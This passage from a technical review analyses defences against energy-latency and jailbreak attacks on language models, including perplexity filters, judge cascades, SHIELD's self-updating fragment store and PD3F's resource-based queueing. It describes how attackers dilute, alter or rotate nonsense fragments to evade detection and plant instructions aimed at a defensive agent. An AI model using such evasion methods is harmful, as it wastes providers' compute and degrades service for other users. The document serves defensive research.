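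|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.73 | Flags | Flags |
| Fluent | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.48 | Flags | Flags |
| Mixed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Passes | Flags |
| Benign code | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Passes | Passes |

Only the weighted rule catches the mixed prompt, which is mildly suspicious on both measures. However, the fluent prompt barely exceeds the threshold because its low perplexity lowers its score. If the training set contained mostly nonsense attacks, the classifier would probably give perplexity more weight and miss the fluent prompt.

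Some evidence from jailbreak detection suggests that weighing scores helps. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) combined a separate classifier with a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the target model's internal activations. The combination could be more robust than either part alone, apparently because the two picked up different signs of an attack. *Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) similarly combines an embedding search with trained classifiers.

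### Wang and colleagues' hybrid

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Perplexity-MAS Framework for Proactive Jailbreak Attack Detection*, joined a perplexity filter to a "multi-agent system" (MAS). The three agents seem to be fairly simple scoring functions, not separate language models. One looks for phrases such as "ignore" or "bypass", one for structures such as role-play instructions and lists of rules, and one for words in common with known jailbreaks. The system blocks a prompt if

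0.60 × intent + 0.30 × structure + 0.10 × similarity − penalty ≥ 0.053

The penalty is 0.15 when all three scores are below 0.10, and zero otherwise. The threshold is low enough that an intent score of 0.10 or a structure score of 0.18 blocks a prompt even if the other scores are zero. The weighted sum therefore works almost like a rule that blocks a prompt whenever either of those two agents flags it.

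Wang and colleagues tested a perplexity filter combined with agents on 75 jailbreak prompts and 75 benign ones. The filter caught 53 of the attacks, and the agents caught 14 of the remaining 22, for a total of 67 (89.3%) with no false alarms. The filter with only one agent caught 76% to 79% of attacks, so the agents seem to have caught mostly different prompts.

The test does not match the design, though, because the design sends prompts with low perplexity straight to the target model and only suspicious ones to the agents. The 22 missed attacks all had low perplexity, so the agents would never have read them. Wang and colleagues ran those prompts through the agents anyway, so the 89.3% is the result for a rule that flags a prompt if any detector flags it. The system as designed could have caught at most 53 attacks.

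The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence. The researchers selected the benign prompts by hand, none had a perplexity above 27.3, and they tuned the threshold to produce no false alarms. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, zero false alarms out of 75 would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 4%. The paper's figures for the full system's delay are inconsistent. One table gives averages of 8 to 27 milliseconds, and another gives 2.7 seconds.

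Adding a check that does not depend on perplexity should also help against energy-latency attacks. The intent agent would be nearly useless, since a request to describe every spoon in a drawer need not include "bypass". The structure agent might catch some requests with long lists of subtasks, but also many honest ones. Matching words against known attacks could help when an attacker reuses a nonsense fragment, although a long benign text would dilute this score as well.

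### Scoring each segment separately

A system can also split the prompt into segments, run its detectors on each, and flag the prompt if they flag any segment. The detectors flag every segment of a nonsense prompt and the segment of a mixed prompt that contains the nonsense fragment, provided that the boundaries don't split the fragment. This is the most direct way to counter dilution, but longer prompts have more segments that can trigger a false alarm, so false alarms increase with length, as they do for windowed perplexity.

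Running a judge this way also takes a lot of processing time. A 2,000-token prompt has 20 segments of 100 tokens, and at 1.6 seconds each, judging them takes 32 seconds of processing. That is longer than the 24 seconds Phi-3 took for its median answer to a mixed prompt.

A segment detector can miss fluent attacks because the excessive work may come from how the parts combine. One paragraph could list forty kitchen tools and another could ask for a page on each, and neither would look unusual alone. Cunningham and colleagues describe similarly structured jailbreaks, in which the attacker scatters pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and asks the model to put them together. A segment detector therefore works better as an addition to a whole-prompt judge than as a replacement for it.

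### Two cascades with opposite effects

A cascade runs detectors in sequence and can stop early. In an early-reject cascade, such as SHIELD by Sivaroopan and colleagues, the first alarm blocks the prompt. In an early-accept cascade, a prompt that passes the first detector goes straight to the target model, and only suspicious prompts go on to a detector that uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this approach to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on object detection, where a first layer that used little compute dismissed most of the negative examples.

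An early-reject cascade makes the same decisions as the any-fires rule, and an early-accept cascade makes the same decisions as the all-fire rule. The false-alarm rates in the first example are therefore still 2.98% and 0.02%. What changes is the average amount of computation per prompt:

c₁ + s × c₂

Here c₁ and c₂ are the computation times of the two stages, and *s* is the share of prompts that reach the second. Suppose the first stage takes 0.1 seconds and the second, a judge, takes 1.6. If the first stage flags 1% of prompts, an early-reject cascade sends the other 99% to the judge and averages 1.68 seconds. Running both stages on every prompt would take 1.70 seconds, so rejecting early saves almost no time when most prompts are benign. An early-accept cascade that sends 10% of prompts to the judge averages 0.26 seconds.

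In the early-reject cascade, the perplexity filter usually blocks a nonsense prompt but passes a fluent one to the judge. A mixed prompt has to get past both. In the early-accept cascade, the filter sends the nonsense prompt to the judge but accepts the fluent one without sending it on. It also accepts a mixed prompt if the natural text dilutes the nonsense enough to keep the perplexity low.

The first stage of an early-accept cascade therefore needs to detect every kind of attack that the second can detect. Its false alarms matter less, because they lead to another check rather than a refusal. In one version of their jailbreak defence, Cunningham and colleagues trained the first stage for the same task as the second and set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. It sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage, which used roughly three times as much computation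 per input. The first stage accounted for about 77% of the total computation, and by the formula above, the cascade needed about 43% of the computation that running the second stage on all traffic would have needed.

In a later version, the first stage was a linear probe, which adds very little computation because the target model already produces the activations it uses. The complete system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, which is low enough to ease the base-rate problem considerably. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, and the system caught every attack while flagging 0.05% of benign prompts, about one flagged prompt in six would be an attack.

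### A change-point gate for Llama Guard

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested an early-accept cascade whose first stage was their change-point detector, which looks for a lasting rise in the model's uncertainty. Prompts with a high score went to Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, which took about half a second per prompt. Of the 17,297 prompts in the test, 724 (4.2%) were attacks.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Guard calls saved |
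|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 alone | 77% | 85% | 81 | None |
| Llama Guard 1 with the gate | 81% | 82% | 82 | 42.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 alone | 81% | 67% | 73 | None |
| Llama Guard 2 with the gate | 81% | 65% | 73 | 33.8% |

With Llama Guard 1, the gate saved 7,301 calls, or about 67 minutes of processing. Judging from the recall figures, it also let through roughly 20 attacks that the guard would have caught. F1 still rose slightly because false alarms fell from about 180 to 140. Requiring two alarms usually reduces both recall and false alarms. If each missed attack does serious harm, a small rise in F1 is a poor reason to accept the gate.

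The savings depend heavily on the threshold. The researchers reported the threshold that saved the most calls among those that tied for the best F1 when rounded to two decimals. At the thresholds with the highest unrounded F1, the gate saved only 22.3% of calls for Llama Guard 1 and 16.7% for Llama Guard 2. The researchers also chose benign prompts with unusually high perplexity, which made the test hard for perplexity-based gates. The best windowed gates saved 18.2% and 13.5% of calls, and gates using whole-prompt perplexity saved almost none.

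The test used attacks on safety training, so it is weak evidence of how many energy-latency attacks the cascade would catch. Llama Guard detects harmful content and isn't designed to flag a request for lunch ideas that contains a nonsense fragment. A defender would have to replace it with a classifier that detects wasted computation. The gate itself might work for long nonsense suffixes, but probably not for short fragments or fluent attack prompts.

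A gate for energy-latency attacks could instead estimate how long the answer will be. Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict how long a model would reason, using the model's internal state after it read the prompt and before it wrote anything. Given two prompts, the network picked the one with longer reasoning 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They built it to help find attacks without waiting for long answers, but a defender could use it to choose which prompts a judge should read. It could flag fluent attacks that a perplexity gate misses. It would also send many ordinary mathematics problems to the judge, which is acceptable if the judge can recognize them as harmless.

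### What to do with a flagged prompt

Refusing a flagged prompt saves the most computation and does the most harm when the detector is wrong. In the base-rate example, the system would refuse 9,999 legitimate requests to stop 95 attacks. Refusal therefore makes sense mainly for very reliable signals, such as an exact match with a known nonsense fragment.

Removing the nonsense fragment from a mixed prompt lets the system answer the rest. This doesn't help with other prompts, because a fluent prompt has no fragment to remove and a pure nonsense prompt would have nothing left. The system also has to locate where the fragment begins and ends. If it removes a line of code or a foreign name by mistake, the user may get a confident answer to a different question, so the system should show what it removed.

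Jailbreak defences sometimes correct the model's answer instead of the prompt. In *A Hybrid Framework for Detecting and Mitigating Jailbreak Attacks*, a guard model checks the answer, and the system can reject or rewrite unsafe text. Rewriting a needlessly long answer would only add computation.

A lower output limit works against all three kinds of attack because it caps the waste whatever its cause. At the GPT-5.4 price given earlier, reducing the limit from 16,000 tokens to 1,000 cuts the maximum output charge from 24 cents to 1.5 cents. Many honest users would be unaffected because their answers are shorter than that. But GPT-5's answers to ordinary prompts averaged 1,933 tokens in BenchOverflow, so a limit of 1,000 would cut off many legitimate answers from a model like that. The limit should also depend on the prompt, not just the account. Sivaroopan and colleagues criticise a defence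 that gradually lowers a suspected attacker's token limit, because the attacker can switch accounts and other users can still send the same attack.

Asking the user is a reasonable response to uncertain cases. The system could point to the odd line and ask whether it belongs there, or say that the request needs a very long answer and offer a shorter one. An honest user loses a few seconds, and someone who pasted text from a document may learn that it contained something strange. An attacker can confirm the request, so the system still needs an output limit even after the user confirms. When an automated program calls the model, there may be nobody to reply, so a lower output limit is probably the better default.

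## SHIELD: benchmark results and case studies of a combined detector

Sivaroopan and colleagues built SHIELD to stop energy-latency attacks and released it in January 2026. They tested it on nonsense prompts, fluent prompts and a set that they class as mixed, so their results bear more directly on these attacks than the jailbreak tests do. SHIELD is an early-reject cascade with an added program that analyses any attack that gets past every detector and updates the defence.

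### How SHIELD handles a prompt

A prompt goes through up to three stages before it reaches the target model:

1. The system computes an embedding of the whole prompt and compares it with the embeddings of stored attacks. It rejects the prompt if one of them is too similar.
2. It searches the prompt for an exact copy of any stored attack fragment, and rejects the prompt if it finds one.
3. A language-model judge reads the prompt alongside stored attacks that the similarity search retrieved, and labels it benign or malicious.

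The second stage uses the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, a standard method from 1977 for finding one string inside another. When a partial match fails, the algorithm uses repeated parts of the fragment it is searching for to work out where to resume, so it never rereads the prompt. Dilution with ordinary text doesn't affect this stage, because it only checks whether the fragment appears somewhere in the prompt.

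If the target model then runs to its token limit, SHIELD treats the prompt as a possible missed attack and starts the Knowledge Updating Agent, which is built on a language model. The agent first compares the prompt with short descriptions of known attack types. Then it cuts the prompt into segments, varies them, and runs them on an isolated copy of the target model to find the part that causes the long output. It adds that part to the store.

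For an unfamiliar type of attack, the agent also writes a new description and starts a second program, the Prompt Optimization Agent, which searches for a better instruction for the judge. Neither program changes any model's weights, so updates don't require retraining.

### The data and the two baselines

The attack prompts come from AutoDoS, GCG-DoS, EOGen and RL-GOAL. Sivaroopan and colleagues started the database with 15 randomly selected prompts from each, 60 in total. The benign prompts come from five public benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible ending for a passage), MMLU (questions on 57 subjects), HumanEval (164 programming tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science).

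The two baselines are a perplexity filter based on Alon and Kamfonas's work and the judge adapted from Phute and colleagues. The judge had no stored attacks for comparison, so SHIELD had information about each attack that the judge lacked.

The starting examples also came from the same collections as the other attack prompts, so the test measures how well SHIELD recognises more prompts from a method it already has examples of, which is easier than recognising a new method. EOGen creates candidates by splicing earlier ones together, so prompts from one run can share words. AutoDoS prompts all contain a Length Trojan, and if its wording varies little between prompts, a similarity search would match them easily.

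### F1 scores on the four attacks

F1 scores close to 100 are hard to compare by eye, so the table also gives, in brackets, the number of mistakes for every 100 attacks caught. Mistakes here are missed attacks plus false alarms. If a detector catches C attacks and makes M mistakes, then F1 = 2C / (2C + M) as a fraction, which gives

M / C = 2 × (1/F1 − 1)

| Attack | Perplexity filter | Judge alone | SHIELD |
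|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 36.51 (348) | 87.57 (28) | 100 (0) |
| GCG-DoS | 96.07 (8.2) | 96.86 (6.5) | 99.85 (0.3) |
| EOGen | 95.77 (8.8) | 81.34 (46) | 95.32 (9.8) |
| RL-GOAL | 99.19 (1.6) | 93.71 (13) | 99.60 (0.8) |

SHIELD has the best average, at 98.7, compared with 89.9 for the judge and 81.9 for the filter. Most of its lead over the filter comes from AutoDoS, whose fluent prompts the filter was unlikely to catch. SHIELD also clearly improves on the judge on AutoDoS. On GCG-DoS, it makes far fewer mistakes than either baseline. On RL-GOAL, the difference between SHIELD and the filter would amount to one mistake versus two in a set of about 125 attacks.

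On EOGen, the set that is supposed to be mixed, the judge makes nearly five times as many mistakes as SHIELD, but the perplexity filter does slightly better than SHIELD. The filter's result is an exception to the claim in Sivaroopan and colleagues' abstract that SHIELD "consistently outperforms" perplexity-based defences and standalone judges. The gap is only about one mistake per 100 attacks caught, which is too small to establish that the filter is better. Still, SHIELD's three stages and 20-billion-parameter judge brought no improvement over a simple statistical test on the prompts most relevant to mixed attacks.

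The F1 score doesn't show which kind of mistake SHIELD made on EOGen. The same score could mean about 91% recall with no false alarms, if every mistake was a miss, or about 91% precision with perfect recall, if every mistake was a false alarm. The difference matters to anyone considering a perplexity filter, which SHIELD lacks, as a fourth stage. In an early-reject cascade, the filter could catch some of the misses, but it couldn't remove false alarms and might add more.

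Other researchers can't easily check these figures against a common test. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security and language models, still lists standardised benchmarks for resource-exhaustion attacks as a research direction.

### What "mixed" meant in this test

Sivaroopan and colleagues class EOGen as a mix of meaningful and meaningless text, but in one case study they group it with GCG-DoS under "non-semantic" attacks. They also treat RL-GOAL prompts as meaningless, although Manu and colleagues, who invented EOGen and RL-GOAL, attached RL-GOAL's nonsense to a short benign opening.

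It is unclear whether Sivaroopan and colleagues used EOGen fragments alone or attached them to instructions. In describing their data, they mention only "prefixes" that EOGen finds, and they don't give the length of the prompts or the share of nonsense in them.

In a sample run of the Knowledge Updating Agent, the prompt is a one-sentence request to describe the human respiratory system, followed by a garbled phrase. The request is about 11 tokens long and the phrase about 6, so nonsense makes up roughly 35% of the prompt. With the invented figures used earlier for dilution (3 nats per fluent token and 11 per nonsense token), the prompt's perplexity would be about 340, compared with 20 for fluent text alone. If the same phrase followed 1,000 fluent tokens, the perplexity would be about 21.

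A whole-prompt filter could not have scored 95.77 on fragments buried in long documents, so most of the EOGen prompts in the test were probably bare fragments or fragments next to a little ordinary text. The benchmark therefore provides very little evidence about detecting buried fragments.

The judge may have scored low on EOGen because ordinary text hid the nonsense, but the length of the fragments and the judge's instructions could also have contributed. EOGen fragments are much shorter than RL-GOAL's, and a judge might mistake a few stray words for typing errors. The judge was also instructed to look for requests for many outputs or detailed explanations, which describes AutoDoS much better than EOGen. Separating these causes would require a test that puts the same fragments into benign text of several lengths.

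The fragments printed in the SHIELD paper look stranger than a list of English words, with joined words, capitals in the middle of strings and stray groups of letters. This is probably because of how EOGen applies its word list. Manu and colleagues checked each token separately, and many tokens have no leading space, so they run together when the tokenizer turns them back into text. Their own printed example looks the same. One of the SHIELD fragments also begins with the short word that EOGen uses to start its search. Some fragments may have come from the version of EOGen that could use almost the whole vocabulary, but joined tokens are enough to explain most of the printed text.

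A run-together string with odd capitals should be easier for both a perplexity filter and a judge to detect than neatly spaced words. An attacker could get cleaner-looking fragments by restricting the search to tokens that begin with a space, and this test did not measure how well SHIELD would detect them.

### Where the GCG-DoS prompts came from

Sivaroopan and colleagues credit GCG-DoS to Dong and colleagues, whose attack is actually called Engorgio. Zhang and colleagues list the two attacks separately in their survey and credit GCG-DoS to Geiping and colleagues, as do Manu and colleagues. The credit to Dong and colleagues therefore seems most likely to be a citation error. The SHIELD paper's citation for HumanEval also mistakenly points to a paper about slowing down translation software.

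The source matters because the two attacks differ a lot in strength against a chat model. In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024), Geiping and colleagues reported that their attack raised the average answer length of LLaMA-2 chat from 128 tokens to 6,019. Li and colleagues found that Engorgio had a far smaller effect on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Which attack Sivaroopan and colleagues used doesn't change the F1 scores, but it does change how much computation each detection would have saved.

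### How ordinary the benign prompts were

All five benign collections consist of questions for testing models. They include some text that may have high perplexity, such as program code in HumanEval and scientific notation in GPQA. HellaSwag may add a little more because it includes implausible endings by design. This makes the set more varied than plain English questions alone.

It still leaves out much of what causes false alarms in practice. Test questions rarely contain the typos, partially copied URLs, badly scanned pages and sudden language changes found in real traffic. Most are also fairly short, so they don't show how often a detector would flag something in a pasted 20,000-token report.

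The omission is worse for fluent attacks. A multiple-choice question needs a short answer, and even a programming task in HumanEval normally needs one function. Almost nothing in these collections resembles a teacher asking for 30 exercises with worked solutions, or an office worker asking for a long report in 12 sections. AutoDoS prompts are designed to elicit that kind of output. They are much easier to distinguish from exam questions than from honest requests for long work, so the perfect score on AutoDoS probably reflects the choice of benign prompts more than SHIELD's ability to judge intent.

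A more useful test would take requests for long answers from real users and report how many SHIELD rejects.

### What a benign prompt pays

Sivaroopan and colleagues measured an average delay of 97 milliseconds for the similarity search, 63 for exact matching and 1,600 for the judge. If the stages run in sequence, catching an attack takes 97 milliseconds at the first stage and 160 at the second. A benign prompt has to pass all three stages, which takes 1,760 milliseconds.

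In tests by Manu and colleagues, Phi-3 took a median of 9.3 seconds to answer an ordinary instruction. Adding SHIELD would make that about 19% longer, although SHIELD was timed on different hardware. The delay would be more noticeable for a short factual question, or in a chat service that normally starts showing its answer within a fraction of a second.

Sivaroopan and colleagues expect SHIELD to become more efficient as the store grows, because the first two stages will catch more attacks and fewer will reach the judge. This is true only when attacks are common. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack and the first stage catches every one, the average check still takes about 1,758 milliseconds. If half the prompts are attacks that the first stage can recognise, the average drops to about 930 milliseconds.

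The early stages are therefore most useful during a flood of repeated attacks. One instance of the judge, processing prompts one at a time at 1.6 seconds each, can handle 2,250 per hour. An attacker who sent 10,000 copies of a prompt in an hour could create a long queue for other users. If the fragment were already in the store, SHIELD would reject all those copies without using the judge.

A provider could hide most of the delay from honest users by starting the target model and the detectors at the same time, and cancelling the answer if a detector flags the prompt. The target model would then generate text for less than two seconds in response to a flagged attack. This would not reduce the computation the judge needs for each prompt.

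### What the separate parts contribute

In the component test with the clearest result, an automatic search for better wording of the judge's instruction raised F1 on EOGen by about 30 points. F1 can't exceed 100, so the original hand-written instruction must have scored about 70 or less. The baseline judge, which also had a hand-written instruction, scored 81. If the two tests used comparable prompts, SHIELD's judge scored below the baseline before the search and above it afterward.

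Much of SHIELD's advantage on EOGen may therefore come from tuning the instruction, which a defender could do for a standalone judge without building the other stages. The fairest comparison would give the baseline judge an instruction tuned by the same search. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much combining the detectors adds.

In both case studies, the similarity search misses the first attack and the repeat attack, even after the update. The judge catches the repeat attack in one case, and exact matching catches it in the other. The similarity search is still useful because it finds the examples that the judge uses for comparison, but neither case study shows it stopping an attack.

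### A fluent attack learned after one miss

Sivaroopan and colleagues constructed both case studies, rather than taking them from a working service, to illustrate how SHIELD's parts work together. They chose what SHIELD had in its store at the start and what the attacker sent.

In the first case, SHIELD starts with fragments and descriptions for GCG-DoS and RL-GOAL but none for fluent attacks. A user sends an AutoDoS prompt that asks for something sensible, such as a report, and breaks the job into many linked subtasks. The prompt resembles none of the stored nonsense, so it passes the similarity search and exact matching. The judge labels it benign, and the target model writes until it reaches the token limit.

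The Knowledge Updating Agent finds no matching description. By testing variations of the prompt on the isolated model, it finds that the long chain of subtasks causes the excessive output. It writes a description of this new attack type and stores the prompt. The Prompt Optimization Agent then searches for an instruction that covers excessive numbers of subtasks. When another AutoDoS prompt arrives with different wording, the first two stages also miss it, but the judge now labels it malicious.

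The weak point is how little evidence the instruction search has after a single miss. It can test each candidate on only one attack prompt, whereas in the benchmark it had a whole collection of AutoDoS prompts. Recall on one attack is either 0% or 100%, so the search can't use it to choose between a narrow rule and a broad one that both catch the attack. For example, a rule against prompts with more than 20 subtasks and a rule against all requests for reports would both have 100% recall.

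These rules can differ in score only on the benign examples, and the five collections contain few requests for long work. An update after one attack could therefore make the detector start rejecting honest users' requests without lowering its measured score. A provider could have a language model write variations of the missed prompt, collect legitimate requests that look similar, and test each new instruction on both before using it. That would take longer than the automatic update in the case study but would be safer.

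### A short fragment hidden in a long prompt

The second case is a real mixed prompt, a very long story or technical request with a few nonsense words inside it. The ordinary text dominates the embedding, so the similarity search misses the attack. Exact matching also misses it, because SHIELD has a description of nonsense attacks but not the fragment the attacker uses. The judge labels the prompt benign, and the target model runs to its limit.

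This time, the agent recognises the attack type and does not change the judge's instruction. It tests fragments of the prompt on the isolated model and stores the shortest one that causes the long output. When the same fragment later appears in a completely different long prompt, the similarity search misses it again for the same reason, but exact matching finds it and SHIELD rejects the prompt.

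The demonstration is a good argument for exact matching, the only one of the three stages that long benign text cannot weaken. It also shows that SHIELD can miss the first use of any new fragment, since a mixed prompt can pass all three detectors. A windowed perplexity filter might catch that first use, because it doesn't need a record of the fragment.

The sample run about the respiratory system supports this more strongly. Its prompt also got past SHIELD, even though roughly a third of it was nonsense and a basic perplexity filter would probably have flagged it. During the investigation, the agent noticed the garbled phrase by reading the prompt, saw that it resembled a stored fragment, and ran the phrase alone on the isolated model. The model produced 4,096 tokens, and the agent stored the phrase.

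### Isolating a fragment by testing segments

One long answer is weak evidence that a segment causes over-generation, because answer lengths vary widely between runs. Measurements by Manu and colleagues on LLaMA-2-7B help estimate how many runs a reliable test needs. Answers filled the model's 4,096-token context window in 17.4% of runs with an EOGen fragment, 14.0% with random words and 4.7% with an ordinary instruction.

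If a fragment causes a long answer with probability *p*, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With *p* at 17.4%, it takes 16 runs to have a 95% chance of detecting the fragment. A single run would miss it more than four times out of five. On Phi-3, where 52.1% of answers to EOGen fragments filled the window, five runs would be enough. These rates are averages, and Manu and colleagues found large differences between prompts. A fragment that works in only 5% of runs would need 59 runs.

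Ordinary text sometimes produces a long answer too, which creates a second problem. If an instruction does so in 4.7% of runs, the chance of at least one long answer in 16 runs is 54%. An agent that treated any segment with one long answer as adversarial would often store harmless text, and exact matching would then reject every later prompt that contained it.

To avoid this, the agent has to count long answers instead of stopping at the first one. Suppose it runs each segment 60 times and flags the segment if at least six answers fill the window. It would catch about 96% of fragments with a 17.4% rate of such answers, and wrongly flag about 6% of ordinary instructions with a 4.7% rate. It still couldn't distinguish an EOGen fragment from random words, but the two have similar effects on this model.

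A prompt of 2,000 tokens has about two million continuous segments, far too many to test. A quicker method is to cut the prompt in half, test both halves, keep the half that causes long answers, and repeat. After eight rounds, the remaining segment is about eight tokens long. The table estimates testing time from mean times on LLaMA-2-7B of 53 seconds for a fragment alone, 63 for a fragment with an instruction, and 22 for an instruction alone.

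| What the agent tests | Total runs | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| One suspicious phrase, 16 runs | 16 | 14 minutes |
| One suspicious phrase, 60 runs | 60 | 53 minutes |
| 2,000-token prompt by halving, 16 runs per half | 256 | 3 hours |
| 2,000-token prompt by halving, 60 runs per half | 960 | 11 hours |

These figures are somewhat high because the experiment let answers continue to 16,384 tokens. An isolated model that stopped at 4,096 would finish sooner, and a GPU can process several runs at once. However, a cut can split the fragment between the two halves. Testing a third segment that overlaps the cut would solve this, but would increase the number of runs by about half.

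In the sample run, the agent saved a great deal of computation by reading the prompt and testing only the phrase that looked odd. A windowed perplexity filter could also pick out the most suspicious stretch. Without either shortcut, finding the fragment takes about three hours of GPU time, more than 170 times as long as the average mixed attack on the same model. That search is worthwhile only if the fragment comes back often or if removing it prevents many attacks.

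An attacker could exploit this by sending a new fragment every time, so that the investigation wastes more computation than the attack. A provider therefore needs to limit probing. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) proposes a defence for AI agents that use tools, in which recovery after an interruption can draw only on a separate, finite pool of resources. A separate pool would also suit SHIELD, because an attacker who exhausted the budget for investigations would not take capacity from users.

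Honest users would trigger many of the investigations too. Suppose LLaMA-2-7B had a limit of 4,096 tokens and received 999 ordinary instructions and one mixed prompt. At the measured rates, about 47 ordinary answers would reach the limit, and the answer to the mixed prompt would reach it about a quarter of the time. LLaMA-2-7B is a base model, so a chat service should have far fewer ordinary answers that reach the limit. But attacks may also be much rarer than one in a thousand, so most alerts could still come from honest users.

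### Altered fragments and triggers that need their context

Exact matching fails if the attacker changes one character. The SHIELD paper contains an accidental example. It prints the fragment from the respiratory-system prompt in two places, once with an extra letter, so a search for either version would not find the other.

SHIELD could ignore spaces and capitalization when comparing strings, or count strings that differ by only a few characters as matches. Both changes would catch simple variations but make accidental matches more likely. They wouldn't help if the attacker replaced one word with another.

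Changing a fragment may weaken it. On Phi-3, random words filled the window only about a quarter as often as EOGen fragments did, so an attacker who altered a fragment blindly might lose much of its effect. On LLaMA-2, random words did almost as well, so the attacker would lose little. An attacker also doesn't have to alter anything, because a search produces many fragments. Manu and colleagues saved 871 prompts for Phi-3 and 863 for LLaMA-2. If the attacker used each LLaMA-2 fragment only once, exact matching would find no repeats, and investigating all 863 would take about 204 hours of GPU time even at the lowest figure in the table.

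The agent's search for a responsible segment can also fail when a fragment works only in combination with the text around it. LoopLLM, for example, optimises a suffix together with an ordinary request. When the agent separates the two, it may find that neither produces a long answer alone.

The agent would handle this better by deleting one segment at a time from the complete prompt and checking whether the long answers stopped. On LLaMA-2, mixed EOGen prompts filled the window in 25.4% of runs, so 11 short runs in a row after a deletion would be fairly strong evidence that the deleted segment mattered. But if the suffix triggers long answers only with a particular request, exact matching of the suffix may later reject prompts in which it is harmless. Storing the request and suffix together avoids that mistake, but then a small change to the request lets the attack through.

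### A growing store and other limits

Sivaroopan and colleagues acknowledge that the store can grow without limit. If exact matching searches for one fragment at a time, a store of 6,000 fragments takes about 100 times as long to check as the initial 60. Algorithms that search for many strings in one pass would avoid most of this slowdown.

More stored attacks also mean more chances for a benign prompt to resemble one of them. Suppose a benign prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the similarity threshold for each stored attack, independently of the others. The false-alarm rate is then 0.06% with 60 stored attacks and about 9.5% with 10,000. A threshold chosen for a small database therefore can't stay fixed as the database grows. The provider could raise it, merge similar entries or delete entries that haven't matched anything for months. However, an attacker who waited long enough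 could reuse a deleted fragment.

The quality of entries matters as much as their number. Shorter fragments are more likely to appear by accident in benign text, and an agent that trims a phrase too far might store a single ordinary word. An attacker could try to cause this by placing common phrases next to the nonsense. Because the agent reads the attacker's text and can write to the store, the attacker also has a reason to include instructions aimed at the agent. Sivaroopan and colleagues describe protecting defensive language models against such adaptive attackers as an open problem. A sensible precaution is to check each proposed fragment against a large sample of benign text before adding it.

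SHIELD's design assumes that the target model is intact and that the attack comes through the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also cover attacks that don't fit these assumptions, such as BitHydra, which flips bits in a model's stored weights to make its answers longer. After such an attack, the Knowledge Updating Agent could search prompts for a responsible fragment and find none, because the change is in the weights. Another attack, LeechHijack, adds the attacker's own work to an AI agent's reasoning while the agent's output still looks normal. This attack might never reach the token limit, and SHIELD would then not start an investigation.

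## Load tests of defences that measure resource use and output

A defence can measure running time and output length without reading the prompt. A long answer uses the same resources whether the prompt was nonsense, fluent or mixed, so ordinary text around a nonsense fragment can't weaken this signal.

Defences that measure resource use and output detect an attack only after it has begun to waste computation. Heavy use also doesn't prove that there is an attack. The 2026 survey by Zhang and colleagues gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose launch drew so much traffic that its long answers saturated the available hardware and disrupted the service.

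### The five measurements in PD3F

*PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for providers that run their own models. It appeared that November in the Findings of EMNLP, a conference on language processing. Four of the seven researchers also worked on the 2026 survey.

After the model finishes a request, PD3F records five numbers:

- *T*, the running time
- *M*, the peak GPU memory
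- *G*, the peak GPU utilisation
- *L*ᵢₙ, the number of tokens in the prompt
- *L*ₒᵤₜ, the number of tokens in the answer

It compares these with the averages for past benign requests and computes two indices. The consumption index measures how much the request used:

I_c = √(T² + G² + Lₒᵤₜ²) / √(T₀² + G₀² + L₀²)

Here T₀, G₀ and L₀ are the benign averages for running time, GPU utilisation and answer length.

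The tendency index measures whether the request had the usual proportions. It uses T, M, Lᵢₙ and Lₒᵤₜ. PD3F subtracts the mean of these four numbers from each of them to get *u*, does the same with the four benign averages to get *v*, and takes the cosine similarity:

I_t = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

PD3F sets a normal range for each index from the quartiles of its values over past benign requests. A quarter of the values lie below Q₁ and a quarter lie above Q₃. The range runs from Q₁ − λ(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + λ(Q₃ − Q₁), so a larger λ widens it. A few extreme requests in the history won't distort the range much because they have little effect on quartiles.

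### One request worked through

In this invented example, a mixed prompt makes the model write 4,000 tokens:

| | Running time | Peak memory | Peak GPU utilisation | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average benign request | 6 s | 18 GB | 80% | 150 tokens | 200 tokens |
| Mixed attack prompt | 110 s | 20 GB | 95% | 200 tokens | 4,000 tokens |

The consumption index is 4,003 / 215, or 18.6, and the tendency index is 0.76. If the benign quartiles are 0.6 and 1.4 for consumption, and 0.93 and 0.98 for tendency, then with λ at 1.5 the upper limit for consumption is 2.6 and the lower limit for tendency is 0.855. Both indices are therefore abnormal.

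As written, the formulas combine seconds, percentages and tokens without rescaling them, so the largest number dominates. Answer length alone would give a consumption index of 20. An honest user who asked for a 4,000-token story in a prompt as long as the attacker's would get almost the same indices, because none of the five measurements shows whether the user wanted the answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a legitimate request for long text would combine high consumption with a normal tendency index, but their experiments included no such requests.

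### How the user's score orders the queue

PD3F gives each user a separate queue and a score, and serves the users with the highest scores first. Each completed request changes the score by an amount that depends on a constant γ:

| Result | Change in the user's score |
|---|---|
| Both indices normal | Rises by γ / I_c |
| Only one index normal | Falls by γ |
| Neither index normal | Falls by γ × I_c |
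| Long wait without service | Rises by a fraction of γ, up to the starting score |

If a user's score rises too far above its starting value, PD3F resets it to just below that value, which stops the user from building up priority. With a starting score of 100 and γ = 2, the attack in the example lowers its sender's score by 37 points, to 63. A legitimate request with a consumption index of 0.8 raises the score by 2.5 points.

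The score S also determines when PD3F starts trying to end that user's next answer:

L_u = L_min + (S / S₀)(L_max − L_min)

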